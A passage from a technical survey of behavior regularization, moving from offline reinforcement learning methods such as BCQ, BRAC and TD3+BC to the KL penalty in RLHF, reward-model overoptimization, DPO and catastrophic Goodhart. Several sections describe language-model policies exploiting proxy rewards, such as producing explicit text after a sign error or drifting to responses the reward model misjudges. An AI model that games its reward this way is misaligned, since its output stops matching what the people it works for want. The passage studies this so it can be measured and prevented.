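One remedy is to forbid unfamiliar actions. Batch-Constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), by Fujimoto and colleagues, trains a generative model to produce actions like those in the data. In each state, the model generates several candidates, a second network adjusts each one within a small range, and BCQ picks the one with the highest estimated value. The method reduces to imitation with one candidate and no adjustment, and to ordinary Q-learning with unlimited candidates and adjustments.

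For a deterministic environment with finitely many states and actions, they proved that an idealized version does at least as well as the behavior policy from any recorded state, provided the data come in complete trajectories. The practical version learned from 100,000 steps by an expert that acted randomly 30% of the time and had noise added to its other actions, and it clearly outperformed this noisy expert.

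Kumar and colleagues argued that BCQ stays too close to imitation. If the behavior policy is nearly uniform, a policy that has to resemble it will also act almost at random, even though the data cover every action well. They proposed restricting the learned policy's support instead. The policy may distribute its probability freely among actions that the behavior policy takes with probability at least ε, but must give zero to all others.

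Unlike a support constraint, a KL penalty can restrict a good action that is common in the data while letting the policy exploit an overestimated action that is rare. Suppose ten actions are equally common in the data, one is worth 1 and the others are worth 0. With β = 1, the exponential tilt chooses the good action only 23% of the time, whereas a support constraint lets the policy always choose it. Now add an eleventh action, which the behavior policy takes once in 1,000 times and the value function wrongly scores at 10. The tilt multiplies that action's weight by exp(10), about 22,000, so the policy takes it 95% of the time. A support constraint with a threshold of 1% excludes it whatever its score.

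The support is hard to estimate when states and actions are continuous, because a dataset rarely contains two actions from exactly the same state, so we can't simply count them. BEAR, the algorithm of Kumar and colleagues, approximates the constraint with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two samples of actions using the similarities within each sample and between the two. In their simulations, MMD computed from a few samples depended mostly on the support and little on the density inside it. BEAR improved on BCQ when the data came from a mediocre or random policy. Replacing MMD with KL made BEAR worse on mediocre data, even after they tuned the KL version by hand.

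### Behavior Regularized Actor Critic

By 2019 the competing methods differed in so many details that nobody knew which ones mattered. Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, built a common framework to find out, called Behavior Regularized Actor Critic (BRAC). An actor-critic algorithm trains two networks. The critic estimates Q, and the actor is the policy, which training adjusts to choose actions that the critic rates highly. A divergence D from the behavior policy π₀ can enter in either place. In the critic's training target, it lowers the value of the next state:

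r + γ · [Q̄(s′, a′) − β · D(π(·|s′), π₀(·|s′))], with a′ drawn from π.

Here Q̄ is a slowly updated copy of the critic. In the actor's objective, the divergence counts against the policy directly:

E[Q(s, a)] − β · D(π(·|s), π₀(·|s)), with a drawn from π.

The version called value penalty includes the penalty in both formulas, so a state loses value if the policy will have to depart from the data later on. At γ = 0.99, a constant divergence of 1 at every future step would lower the value by about 100β. The version called policy regularization sets β to zero in the first formula, which leaves only the penalty on divergence in the current state.

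Wu and colleagues compared four ways to measure D. The first was MMD, as in BEAR. The second was KL divergence computed with a cloned policy, a network trained to imitate the recorded actions. The third estimated KL with a discriminator network instead, which avoids cloning. The fourth used a discriminator to estimate the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

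The test data came from partially trained policies for four simulated robots (Ant, Half-Cheetah, Hopper and Walker2d). A million steps were recorded for each robot at each of five noise settings, giving 20 datasets. For every variant and robot, a search over six policy learning rates and five penalty strengths selected the combination with the best average return across the robot's five datasets.

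After this tuning, the choice of divergence hardly mattered. All four variants improved substantially on the policy that had collected the data, and none was consistently best. The value penalty was slightly better than policy regularization in most cases, but slightly more sensitive to its settings. A fixed β did a little better than BEAR's adaptive one. In the BEAR runs, the adaptive coefficient kept rising and the policy almost never satisfied the MMD limit, so in practice the constraint acted as a strong penalty. The KL value penalty clearly outperformed BCQ, while SAC without any behavior penalty failed on three of the four robots.

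These results contradict the claim that MMD is better than KL. Wu and colleagues found that reusing the best MMD settings for KL would have made KL look worse because of the settings, not the divergence. They tuned each divergence separately, which makes their comparison the more convincing one for these robots, but it doesn't refute the argument for support constraints. Wu and colleagues suspect that noise in their data varied the states more than the actions taken in each state, which would leave little difference between support and density constraints. They expected the difference to matter more in problems with few states, and the example with eleven actions is one.

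### When value errors outweigh the penalty

BRAC did much worse on D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets about 0 and an expert about 100. Across 15 datasets for three robots, BRAC's policy-regularized version averaged 19, while plain imitation averaged 40. On expert data, the policy-regularized version averaged 3, which is surprising because its regularization is supposed to keep the policy near the expert.

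Kostrikov, Tompson and colleagues (2021) argued in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Fisher Divergence Critic Regularization* that the critic gets no training signal for actions outside the data, so its estimates there can be extreme enough to outweigh any penalty on the actor. Their example has a single state and actions from −1 to 1. The dataset's actions are spread evenly from −0.25 to 0.25, where the reward is |a| − 0.125. The best actions are therefore the two ends of the dataset's range, and any action beyond them is disastrous. The behavior model is a Laplace distribution, whose log-probability falls linearly on either side of its peak.

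No β works well here. The actor maximizes the estimated reward plus β times the log-probability. If the critic continues the upward slope of the reward past the data, its estimate rises by 1 for each unit of |a|, while the best-fitting Laplace log-probability falls by 8. When β is below 1/8, the sum rises all the way to ±1, far outside the data, and when β is above 1/8, it peaks at 0, the worst recorded action. Kostrikov and colleagues saw much the same pattern with a trained network.

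Their algorithm, Fisher-BRC, builds the behavior policy into the critic:

Q(s, a) = log π₀(a|s) + O(s, a).

The offset O is a neural network, and training penalizes the square of its slope with respect to the action. O must vary enough on recorded actions to fit the rewards, but the penalty keeps it nearly flat elsewhere, so the estimate declines along with log π₀. In the toy problem, this puts the peaks at the correct positions, ±0.25. Without the slope penalty, performance collapsed on most D4RL tasks. A coefficient ten times the default improved performance on expert data but reduced it on mediocre data.

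However, a much simpler method soon matched these results. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, took an existing algorithm called TD3 and added an imitation term to the actor's objective. Their method, TD3+BC, maximizes

λ · Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²,

where a is the recorded action. For Gaussian policies of a fixed width, the squared distance between their means is a KL penalty up to a constant factor. The weight λ is 2.5 divided by the average size of Q over a batch of data. If all value estimates become ten times too large, λ shrinks tenfold and the imitation term keeps its relative strength. That deals with general inflation of the values, though not with a critic that ranks the actions wrongly.

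The table gives average D4RL scores for the three robots, taken from Fujimoto and Gu's experiments and the earlier BRAC results they cite.

| Source of the data | Imitation | BRAC, policy regularization | Fisher-BRC | TD3+BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 4 | 12 | 15 | 8 |
| Medium policy | 26 | 49 | 73 | 74 |
| Medium policy's training history | 21 | 15 | 41 | 33 |
| Medium and expert mixed | 56 | 15 | 97 | 104 |
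| Expert | 91 | 3 | 100 | 108 |

TD3+BC also trained in 39 minutes, compared with over two hours for Fisher-BRC. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes it as a simple and strong baseline, and notes that TD3 uses the smaller of two critics' estimates, which reduces overestimation before the imitation term has any effect.

Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) introduced ReBRAC in *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*. The algorithm restores BRAC's penalty on the critic alongside the one on the actor, with a separate coefficient for each. It also uses deeper networks and layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside the critic and seems to prevent extreme values on unfamiliar inputs. Across three groups of D4RL tasks, the full method averaged 72.2. Removing the critic's penalty left the score almost unchanged at 71.5, but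 removing the actor's penalty cut it to 11.4.

With both penalties still in place but no layer normalization, the average was 38.0, and the score fell to zero on AntMaze, where a four-legged robot is rewarded only for reaching the end of a maze. Kostrikov and colleagues were therefore right that a penalty on the actor is not always enough, but their special form of critic is not the only solution. ReBRAC uses the same two penalties as BRAC, so the results also suggest that BRAC's low D4RL scores came largely from its tuning and network design.

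### Learning from a poor behavior policy

Staying close to the data limits performance when the data come from a bad policy. Hu, Ma and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Iteratively Refined Behavior Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* by training three reference policies, one each on the best, middle and worst 5% of trajectories in the same dataset. They then ran TD3 with a penalty for deviating from each reference. The learned policy always performed about as well as its reference or better, but the best reference led to far better policies than the worst.

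One method updates the reference policy during training. The first update starts from the behavior policy, and each later one maximizes estimated value minus β times the KL divergence from the previous policy. Each update multiplies an action's previous probability by an exponential function of its estimated value, so an action with zero probability stays at zero. In theory, the policy can therefore move far from the behavior policy without leaving the support of the data. Hu and colleagues proved that, with finitely many states and actions and exact value estimates, the method converges to the best policy that uses only recorded actions.

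They tested this on a seven-by-seven grid with the goal at the upper right and a behavior policy that moved down or left 80% of the time. The moving reference led to the optimal route at every penalty strength they tried, but a fixed reference did not when the penalty was strong.

With neural networks, the pure version performed badly. In trust-region control, a moving reference needs fresh data to correct the proxy, and offline training collects none. Hu and colleagues attribute the poor performance to small optimization errors that carry over from one update to the next. Gaussian policies, which are common in robotics, also give every action some probability, so the guarantee about support no longer excludes any action. Hu and colleagues had to restore part of the original penalty, and usually gave the moving reference a weight of 0.5 or 0.7 and the behavior policy the rest. A weight of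 0.1 for the moving reference gave good results early in training, but the large weight on the behavior policy then limited the final result. With a weight of 0.9, the policy improved during training but could still end up poor. The mixed version averaged 80 on the D4RL robot tasks, compared with 68 for TD3+BC.

*Behavior Proximal Policy Optimization* (Zhuang, Lei and colleagues, 2023) also updates the reference policy during training, using PPO's clipped density ratios. It starts from a policy that imitates the data and improves it in steps, narrowing the clipping band as training goes on. Without the narrowing, the density ratio relative to the original policy drifted outside the intended band, and training sometimes crashed.

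The method worked better with a value function estimated once, for the behavior policy, than with one re-estimated for each new policy. The single estimate uses only the next actions recorded in the data and never takes a maximum over untried actions, so the bias cannot compound. On nine robot datasets, the method averaged a score of 83, compared with 62 for the imitation policy it started from. On the four harder AntMaze tasks, it started from a policy that imitated only the successful trajectories, so part of the gain there came from a better starting policy.

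### The estimated behavior policy

A dataset contains actions but not the probabilities with which the behavior policy chose them. The KL penalty in BRAC and the critic in Fisher-BRC both need log π₀(a|s), so a network has to estimate it, and errors in the estimate change which actions are penalized. In the toy problem of Kostrikov and colleagues, the true behavior policy is uniform between −0.25 and 0.25 and zero outside, so an exact KL penalty would be constant within that range and infinite beyond it. The difficulty came from modeling this policy with a poorly fitting Laplace distribution, combined with the critic's extrapolation. For the D4RL tasks, they used a mixture of five Gaussians because some density models assign unreliable probabilities to unfamiliar actions.

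Zhuang and colleagues' lower bound on improvement accounts for error in the estimated behavior policy, π̂₀, by subtracting a term proportional to the average of 1 − π̂₀(a|s), where a is the recorded action. This is a crude measure of the error. If the behavior policy chooses evenly among ten actions, a perfect estimate still gives a value of 0.9, and more data will not reduce it.

TD3+BC avoids density estimation by comparing the policy's action directly with the recorded one. However, it measures the difference with squared error, which favors the average of the recorded actions, and that average can be worse than any of them. For example, if half the drivers in a dataset pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average action is to drive into it.

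A diffusion policy can represent both options, because it generates an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. Diffusion-QL trains such a policy to imitate the data while also raising the estimated value of its actions. In the comparison by Hu and colleagues, it averaged 75 on six AntMaze datasets, compared with 27 for TD3+BC, but took about five times as long to train. ReBRAC later averaged 77 on the same datasets with an ordinary deterministic policy, so Diffusion-QL's lead over TD3+BC alone doesn't show that diffusion was necessary. The teams tuned their methods differently, and the two-point difference between ReBRAC and Diffusion-QL means little.

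### Choosing a penalty without testing the policy

All these methods require choosing a penalty strength, and a good choice depends on the data. Hu and colleagues found that expert datasets need a stronger penalty than mediocre ones. In a simulator, researchers can train with many settings and keep the one with the highest real return, as Wu and colleagues did, but a hospital with only its records cannot do this safely.

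Learned value estimates cannot replace tests in the real environment. Wu and colleagues compared the average learned Q with real performance across settings and found it a poor guide, even when the values stayed within a reasonable range. One would expect this, because the policy has already been optimized against the estimate, and a weak penalty can raise the estimate by letting the policy exploit more errors. For ReBRAC, Tarasov and colleagues calculated that a user would have to try about ten trained policies in the real environment to reach its best results. Zhuang and colleagues' method updates its reference policy only when the new policy has a higher expected return than the old one, but a fixed dataset can only provide an estimate of that return.

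A policy with a good average score can also be unreliable. Fujimoto and Gu ran ten episodes with each finished policy and found that the worst episode was often far below the average, for their own method as well as its competitors. Performance also changed considerably between evaluations near the end of training, so the result depended on when training stopped. Policies trained with TD3 in the live environment were much steadier. Fujimoto and Gu attribute the difference to states missing from the dataset, for which neither the critic nor the imitation term had any training examples.

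## The KL penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reference policy is a language model, so engineers can compute the exact probability it gives any response instead of estimating it from data, as offline reinforcement learning can require. The trained model produces new responses throughout training, and a reward model scores them. The KL penalty is the usual way to discourage responses unlike those that annotators compared.

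### From melodies to summaries

Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, applied this penalty to networks that generate sequences. They trained a network to predict the next note in 30,000 songs, but its melodies were dull, and 63% of the notes belonged to an excessively repeated run. They then wrote a reward based on rules of composition, such as staying in key, and trained a copy of the network to maximize it while staying close to the original. They wanted varied output, and because the rules covered only part of what makes a melody pleasant, they also wanted the copy to retain what the original had learned from real songs. Excessive repetition almost disappeared, and listeners preferred the new melodies. When the copy was trained without the penalty, its notes had a typical probability of about 1 in 38 under the original, the same as the chance of picking any one of the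 38 options at random.

In a second experiment, the network wrote molecules as strings of characters. It could exploit the reward by repeatedly producing the one-letter molecule N or a long chain of carbon atoms, so the researchers added penalties for both. The final network still favored simple, carbon-heavy molecules, and its average score for drug-likeness fell from 0.678 to 0.417. Jaques and colleagues note that carbon was already very likely under the original network. A KL penalty offers little protection against an exploit that the reference policy already produces often.

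In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues combined the KL penalty with a reward model trained on human choices. They used a 774-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2. They wanted the penalty to preserve variety, as Jaques and colleagues had, and to keep the policy where the reward model was valid. In one task, annotators picked the most positive continuation of a story, judging only style, so the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic. When they trained the model without the penalty on an automatic measure of positive sentiment, it wrote ungrammatical strings of words such as "easily" and "instantly".

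A programming error once reversed the sign of the reward, but a second reversed sign meant that training still favored natural language. The model learned to write sexually explicit text whatever the opening of the story, because annotators had been told to rate such text very low. The KL penalty kept the text fluent but did not limit its content.

Ziegler and colleagues also introduced the adaptive coefficient to this setting. After each batch, they updated β by

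β_new = β · (1 + 0.1·e), where e = (KL − target)/target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2.

If the target is 10 nats and the measured KL is 11, β rises by 1%. It can never change by more than 2% in one step, so doubling it takes at least 35 steps. The adjustment was mainly meant to make experiments comparable, since runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at very different KL divergences. The targets were 10 nats for positive sentiment and 6 for vivid description.

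Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarize Reddit posts. Their reference policy was a model already trained on human-written summaries (supervised fine-tuning). They used the KL penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and to keep its summaries close to those the reward model saw in training.

They also tested what happens when the penalty is too weak by training policies with a range of coefficients against an early reward model and having annotators compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but stronger optimization made them worse, until the reward model's predictions ran opposite to human preferences. One policy reached a KL of 250, which is more than 5 nats per token, since summaries had at most 48 tokens (words or pieces of words).

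The penalty can also be too strong. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports that human ratings were poor with penalty coefficients of both 0 and 2, and best at about 0.01 to 0.02.

### The penalty for each token

A language model produces a response one token at a time, and the probability of the response is the product of the token probabilities. The logarithm of the density ratio is therefore a sum over tokens. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes, implementations usually charge each token for its own term and add the reward model's score at the end:

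reward for token t = −β · [log π(yₜ | x, earlier tokens) − log π₀(yₜ | x, earlier tokens)], plus r(x, y) if t is the last token.

Suppose a response has three tokens. The trained policy gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, and the reference policy gives them 0.25, 0.8 and 0.3. The ratios are 2, 1 and 3, and their logarithms are 0.69, 0 and 1.10. With β = 0.1 and a reward-model score of 1.5 added at the last token, the rewards for the three tokens are −0.07, 0 and 1.5 − 0.11 = 1.39. The total is 1.32, which equals 1.5 minus 0.1 times log 6.

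This sum is a one-sample estimate of the KL penalty. It can be negative for a particular response, because a token that has become less likely than it was under the reference receives a small bonus, but its average over the policy's own responses is the KL divergence, which cannot be negative. Applying the penalty to each token also indicates where a response departed from the reference, whereas the reward model only scores the whole response.

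### A reward model in place of the human

Measuring in detail how quality rises and then falls would take an impractical number of human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the human with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They generated 100,000 comparisons by marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred, kept 10% for testing, and trained proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. In the main experiments, they optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score. The GPT-3 models in these experiments are now old and small, but *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses the same setup.

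Gao and colleagues optimized using reinforcement learning with PPO and using best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the initial policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They included a KL penalty in only one of the PPO experiments.

Best-of-n has a known KL divergence. Let u be the fraction of possible responses that score below a given response. Any of the n draws could produce that response, and the other n − 1 must all score lower, so its density ratio is n·uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the selected responses gives, if ties are negligible,

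KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10.0 nats for n = 60,000. Sixty times as many samples add only about 4 nats, and no response can become more than n times as likely.

### Where the gold score peaks

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and the gold score is shifted so that this policy averages zero. For each method, Gao and colleagues fitted a curve for the gold score as a function of d, with constants a and b that depend on the method and the proxy. Setting a curve's slope to zero gives its peak.

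| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score | d(a − b·d) | d(a − b·log d) |
| Value of d at the peak | a/(2b) | exp(a/b − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | a²/(4b) | b·exp(a/b − 1) |
| Value of d where the gain is gone | a/b | exp(a/b) |

A caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum best-of-n score, but it is the position of the maximum. Relative to the KL at its peak under each method, the score loses its entire gain at four times that KL under best-of-n and about 7.4 times under reinforcement learning.

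The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it then accurately predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The curve for reinforcement learning is less reliable near the start, where its slope is infinite.

The gold score peaked higher with larger proxies. For reinforcement learning, one value of a fitted every proxy size, while b fell as the proxy grew. Small changes in b can move the peak a long way. If a = 1 and b = 1/3, the gold score peaks at 55 nats. Reducing b to 0.3 moves the peak to 106 nats but raises it by only 26%. A KL budget that suits one reward model may therefore be badly wrong for another.

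Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than the smaller one because it started from a higher gold score. The two policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, although a more capable policy might be expected to exploit the proxy sooner.

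Gao and colleagues considered whether random error in the proxy could explain the decline. If the proxy score is the gold score plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed, selecting for a higher proxy score raises the expected gold score by a fixed fraction of the proxy's increase. The expected gold score never falls, so the decline must come from another kind of error. They attributed it mainly to responses unlike the proxy's training data, such as very long answers when longer answers had always been better in that data.

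### The penalty as early stopping

In one experiment, Gao and colleagues trained policies against a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters, using KL penalties of several strengths. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, but at any given divergence the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. The penalty therefore affected the gold score in the same way as stopping an unpenalized run early.

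In this experiment, the penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence without measurably raising the gold score. The gap between the two scores therefore widened, and the additional proxy reward came from the proxy's errors. The proxy score probably rose because the penalty moves training toward the exponential tilt, which has the highest proxy reward for its KL divergence.

The researchers warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, and they mostly used PPO's defaults. Their runs without an explicit KL penalty were still regularized, because PPO limits how far each update moves from a recent policy, which also slows the drift from the initial policy. They did not know why this implicit penalty seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit one.

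The result is evidence that a KL penalty does not lead to better policies than those unpenalized training passes through. It is weaker evidence against using a penalty at all, since a penalty can keep the policy near the peak, which is much better than training past it. The InstructGPT ratings fit this reading because, among runs of equal length, one with a coefficient of 0 can go past its peak, while one with a coefficient of 0.02 settles near it and one with a coefficient of 2 barely changes the policy.

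With early stopping, engineers can save copies of the model at many KL divergences during a single run, whereas each value of β they test requires a separate run. However, a penalized run levels off, so the exact moment of stopping matters less. Both methods require measuring the true reward at several points.

The experiment by Gao and colleagues cannot test the penalty's other purposes very well, because it measured only what the gold model rewarded. Ziegler and colleagues, for example, relied on the penalty to keep text coherent, which their annotators did not judge. If the gold model and the proxy share an error, exploiting that error looks like improvement.

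*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) objects to relying on the penalty because a KL limit shrinks the set of policies available to training, but training still maximizes the same faulty proxy within that set. It favors correcting the reward itself. Gao and colleagues' results support the objection, since larger and better-trained proxies raised the peak score under the gold-standard reward model, while the penalty did not.

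### Comparing methods by KL

Gao and colleagues warned against using KL to compare how strongly different methods optimize. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same improvement or the same decline. Without a penalty, the KL in reinforcement learning grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

Much of a policy's KL divergence may be unrelated to reward. Suppose a chatbot learns to open every response with a greeting that the initial policy used once in 1,000 times, and the reward model ignores greetings. This adds 6.9 nats, more than the entire divergence of best-of-1,000, without changing the proxy or gold score. A small but well-chosen change can also alter behavior substantially while adding little KL divergence. When the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score instead of KL divergence, reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked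 much more alike. Reinforcement learning had a larger gap between proxy and gold scores at first but reached a higher peak gold score.

Their curve also gives an estimate of the value of fresh comparisons. Suppose that engineers collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model k times, that each round covers a distance of d/k, and that a and b stay the same. Adding up the rounds gives

R = d(a − b·log d + b·log k).

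The first retraining (k = 2) adds 0.69·b·d, and the next adds 0.41·b·d. Gao and colleagues calculated this under simplifying assumptions and had not tested it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that later work also found that retraining reward models slows overoptimization, but with diminishing gains.

### Training without a separate reward model

Direct alignment methods train the policy on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model. The best known, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), rearranges the exponential tilt as r(y) = β·log[π(y)/π₀(y)] + β·log Z. For two responses to the same prompt, the term with Z cancels, so the difference in reward is β times the difference between their log density ratios. DPO puts this difference into the Bradley–Terry model, in place of the difference between a reward model's scores, and adjusts π to make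 the annotators' choices as probable as possible.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that overoptimization still occurs with these algorithms. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters from the open Pythia family to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two relatives with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, at seven values of β. For all three methods, the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With a small β, performance often peaked after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately. Of the three methods, IPO was the least prone to overoptimization.

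Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n curve, did about as well. The data support a rise and fall in win rate more clearly than they support either formula.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to a loss that many different policies can minimize. Suppose there are three possible responses, and the reference policy gives the first two equal probability. One annotator prefers the first to the second, and another prefers the second. DPO's loss is lowest when the trained policy also gives these two responses equal probability. A policy that gives them 50% each achieves this, but so does one that gives them 5% each and gives 90% to the third response, which no annotator has seen.

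In ordinary RLHF, the penalty would discourage that shift, because the policy would sample the third response during training and be penalized for its density ratio. DPO's loss includes density ratios only for responses in the dataset. In a small simulated problem with a single recorded preference, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences absent from the data.

### Later experiments with trained reward models

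Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They asked how the best KL budget depends on the number of comparisons M, which Gao and colleagues had not been able to describe cleanly. In their theoretical model, where rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, no policy can gain more than

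σ · sqrt(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL budget and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit holds because a policy close to the reference can only select so strongly for high rewards. The second holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of these is only so far above average. A budget much larger than log(pM) cannot be put to good use, so each tenfold increase in data justifies only about 2.3 more nats.

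In the experiments, M ranged from 600 to 300,000, and the peak gold score closely followed the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for the square root of M. But log M explained 99.0%, so the exact form remains uncertain for that proxy. Noise in the preferences weakened the fit only slightly. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n and a tilt computed by reweighting sampled responses, without training a policy. Reinforcement learning uses KL much less efficiently, so engineers should not apply the paper's KL budgets, in nats, directly to PPO.

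*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) trained policies with either a KL penalty or an entropy bonus, which rewards varied output without using a reference policy. On the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, the entropy bonus led to rapid overoptimization at learning rates above 10⁻⁷, while training with a KL penalty remained stable at 10⁻⁶. Very tight PPO clipping limited each update but did not solve the problem as the penalty toward a fixed reference did. This suggests that the implicit penalty noted by Gao and colleagues is not always enough. But an entropy bonus itself pushes a policy toward more random text, so the comparison does not show that PPO with neither term would have failed.

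In the same experiments, KL divergence was also an unreliable guide to overoptimization across models of different sizes trained by the same method. With the entropy bonus, the 1B and 6.9B parameter models drifted steadily from their starting points without collapsing immediately, while the 2.8B model overoptimized severely at a similar divergence.

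## Heavy-tailed proxy error: why a small KL divergence can still permit failure

A small KL divergence protects the true reward when the proxy's error has a known limit. Most reward models have no such limit, so it matters how often very large errors occur. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied this case by writing the proxy reward as

U = V + X,

where V is the true reward and X is the error. They proved that the protection depends on the tail of the error, meaning how fast the probability of an error above t shrinks as t grows.

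Let p(t) be the probability that a response sampled from the reference policy scores above t. The score is light-tailed if p(t) shrinks at least as fast as e^(−at) for some a > 0, as it does for a normal distribution. It is heavy-tailed if p(t) eventually exceeds e^(−at) for every a > 0. Lognormal distributions are heavy-tailed, and so are distributions whose tail is a negative power of t. If p(t) = t⁻³, for example, one score in 1,000 exceeds 10, compared with about one in 10²³ for a standard normal distribution.

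### A large gain for almost no divergence

Theorem 1 of the paper applies to any heavy-tailed score with a finite mean. For every target M and every ε > 0, the proof constructs a new score distribution with a mean above M and a KL divergence from the original below ε.

Suppose the scores are shifted so that their original mean is zero, and t is a threshold greater than some number c. We can then form a new distribution by raising the total probability of scores above t from p(t) to c/t and shrinking the probability of all other scores to make room. Within each group, the scores keep their relative odds.

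The mean rises by the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves:

gain = (c/t − p(t)) · (average score above t − average score up to t).

The average above t is greater than t, and the average up to t is negative because the overall average is zero. The distance between them is therefore more than t, and the gain is more than c − t·p(t). When the mean is finite, t·p(t) shrinks to zero as t grows, so the gain is at least about c.

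The density ratio takes only two values, one for each group, so the divergence has two terms:

KL = (1 − c/t) · log[(1 − c/t)/(1 − p(t))] + (c/t) · log[(c/t)/p(t)].

As t grows, 1 − c/t and 1 − p(t) both approach 1, so the first term vanishes. The second term is at most (c/t) · log(1/p(t)), because c/t is below 1. The proof needs a heavy tail here, so that for any a > 0, p(t) is above e^(−at) once t is large enough. Then log(1/p(t)) is below at, and the second term is below ac. Since a can be as small as we like, the KL divergence goes to zero while the gain stays at about c or more. To finish the proof, we choose c greater than M and raise t until the divergence is below ε.

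Suppose that a chatbot's proxy reward exceeds t with probability t⁻³, for any t above 1, and let c = 10.

| Threshold t | Reference probability of exceeding t | New probability | Gain in mean proxy reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.1% | 15 | 0.02 |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.01% | 15 | 0.002 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 |

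The gain is 15 rather than 10 because scores above t average 1.5t with this tail. From each row to the next, the extreme responses become ten times rarer and score ten times higher, so the gain stays the same. The KL divergence depends on how often they occur and on the logarithm of the density ratio, and the logarithm grows far too slowly to offset their increasing rarity. Even a penalty coefficient of 1,000 would subtract only about 0.3 from the gain in the last row. With c = 10,000 and a threshold of one billion, the gain is about 15,000 and the divergence is 0.0005 nats.

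For an exponential tail, p(t) = e^(−t), by contrast, log(1/p(t)) equals t, so the second term is close to (c/t) · t = c. A gain of about 10 by this method therefore requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats, however high the threshold. The exponential tilt achieves a gain of 10 with the smallest possible KL divergence, which is still 7.6 nats.

With a heavy-tailed proxy, the exponential tilt doesn't exist, because its normalizing sum Z is infinite at every β. The KL-penalized objective therefore has no best policy, however large β is.

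### What happens to the true reward

Theorem 1 describes a rise in the proxy reward, which would be harmless if the true reward rose too. Theorem 2 rules this out when the true reward is light-tailed, because a bounded KL divergence then allows only a bounded change in the mean true reward, and this change goes to zero as the divergence does.

Kwa and colleagues prove Theorem 2 with Lagrange multipliers, but it also follows from the formula J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π‖q). The last term never adds anything, so every policy satisfies

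average score ≤ β · KL(π‖π₀) + β · log Z.

We can use the true reward as the score here, and any β for which Z is finite. A light-tailed score has such values of β and a heavy-tailed one has none. If the score is normally distributed under the reference policy with standard deviation σ, the best choice of β gives

rise in average score ≤ σ · sqrt(2 · KL).

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same square-root growth when the tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, and growth proportional to KL when the tails are exponential.

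In the last row of the table, the divergence is 0.00029 nats. If the true reward is normal with standard deviation 1, its mean can change by at most 0.024, while the proxy reward rises by 15. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Their earlier post, *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, explains that "catastrophic" is an analogy with catastrophic forgetting, in which a model completely loses an old task when it learns a new one. In catastrophic Goodhart, the whole benefit of optimization disappears, but the true reward doesn't fall below where it started.

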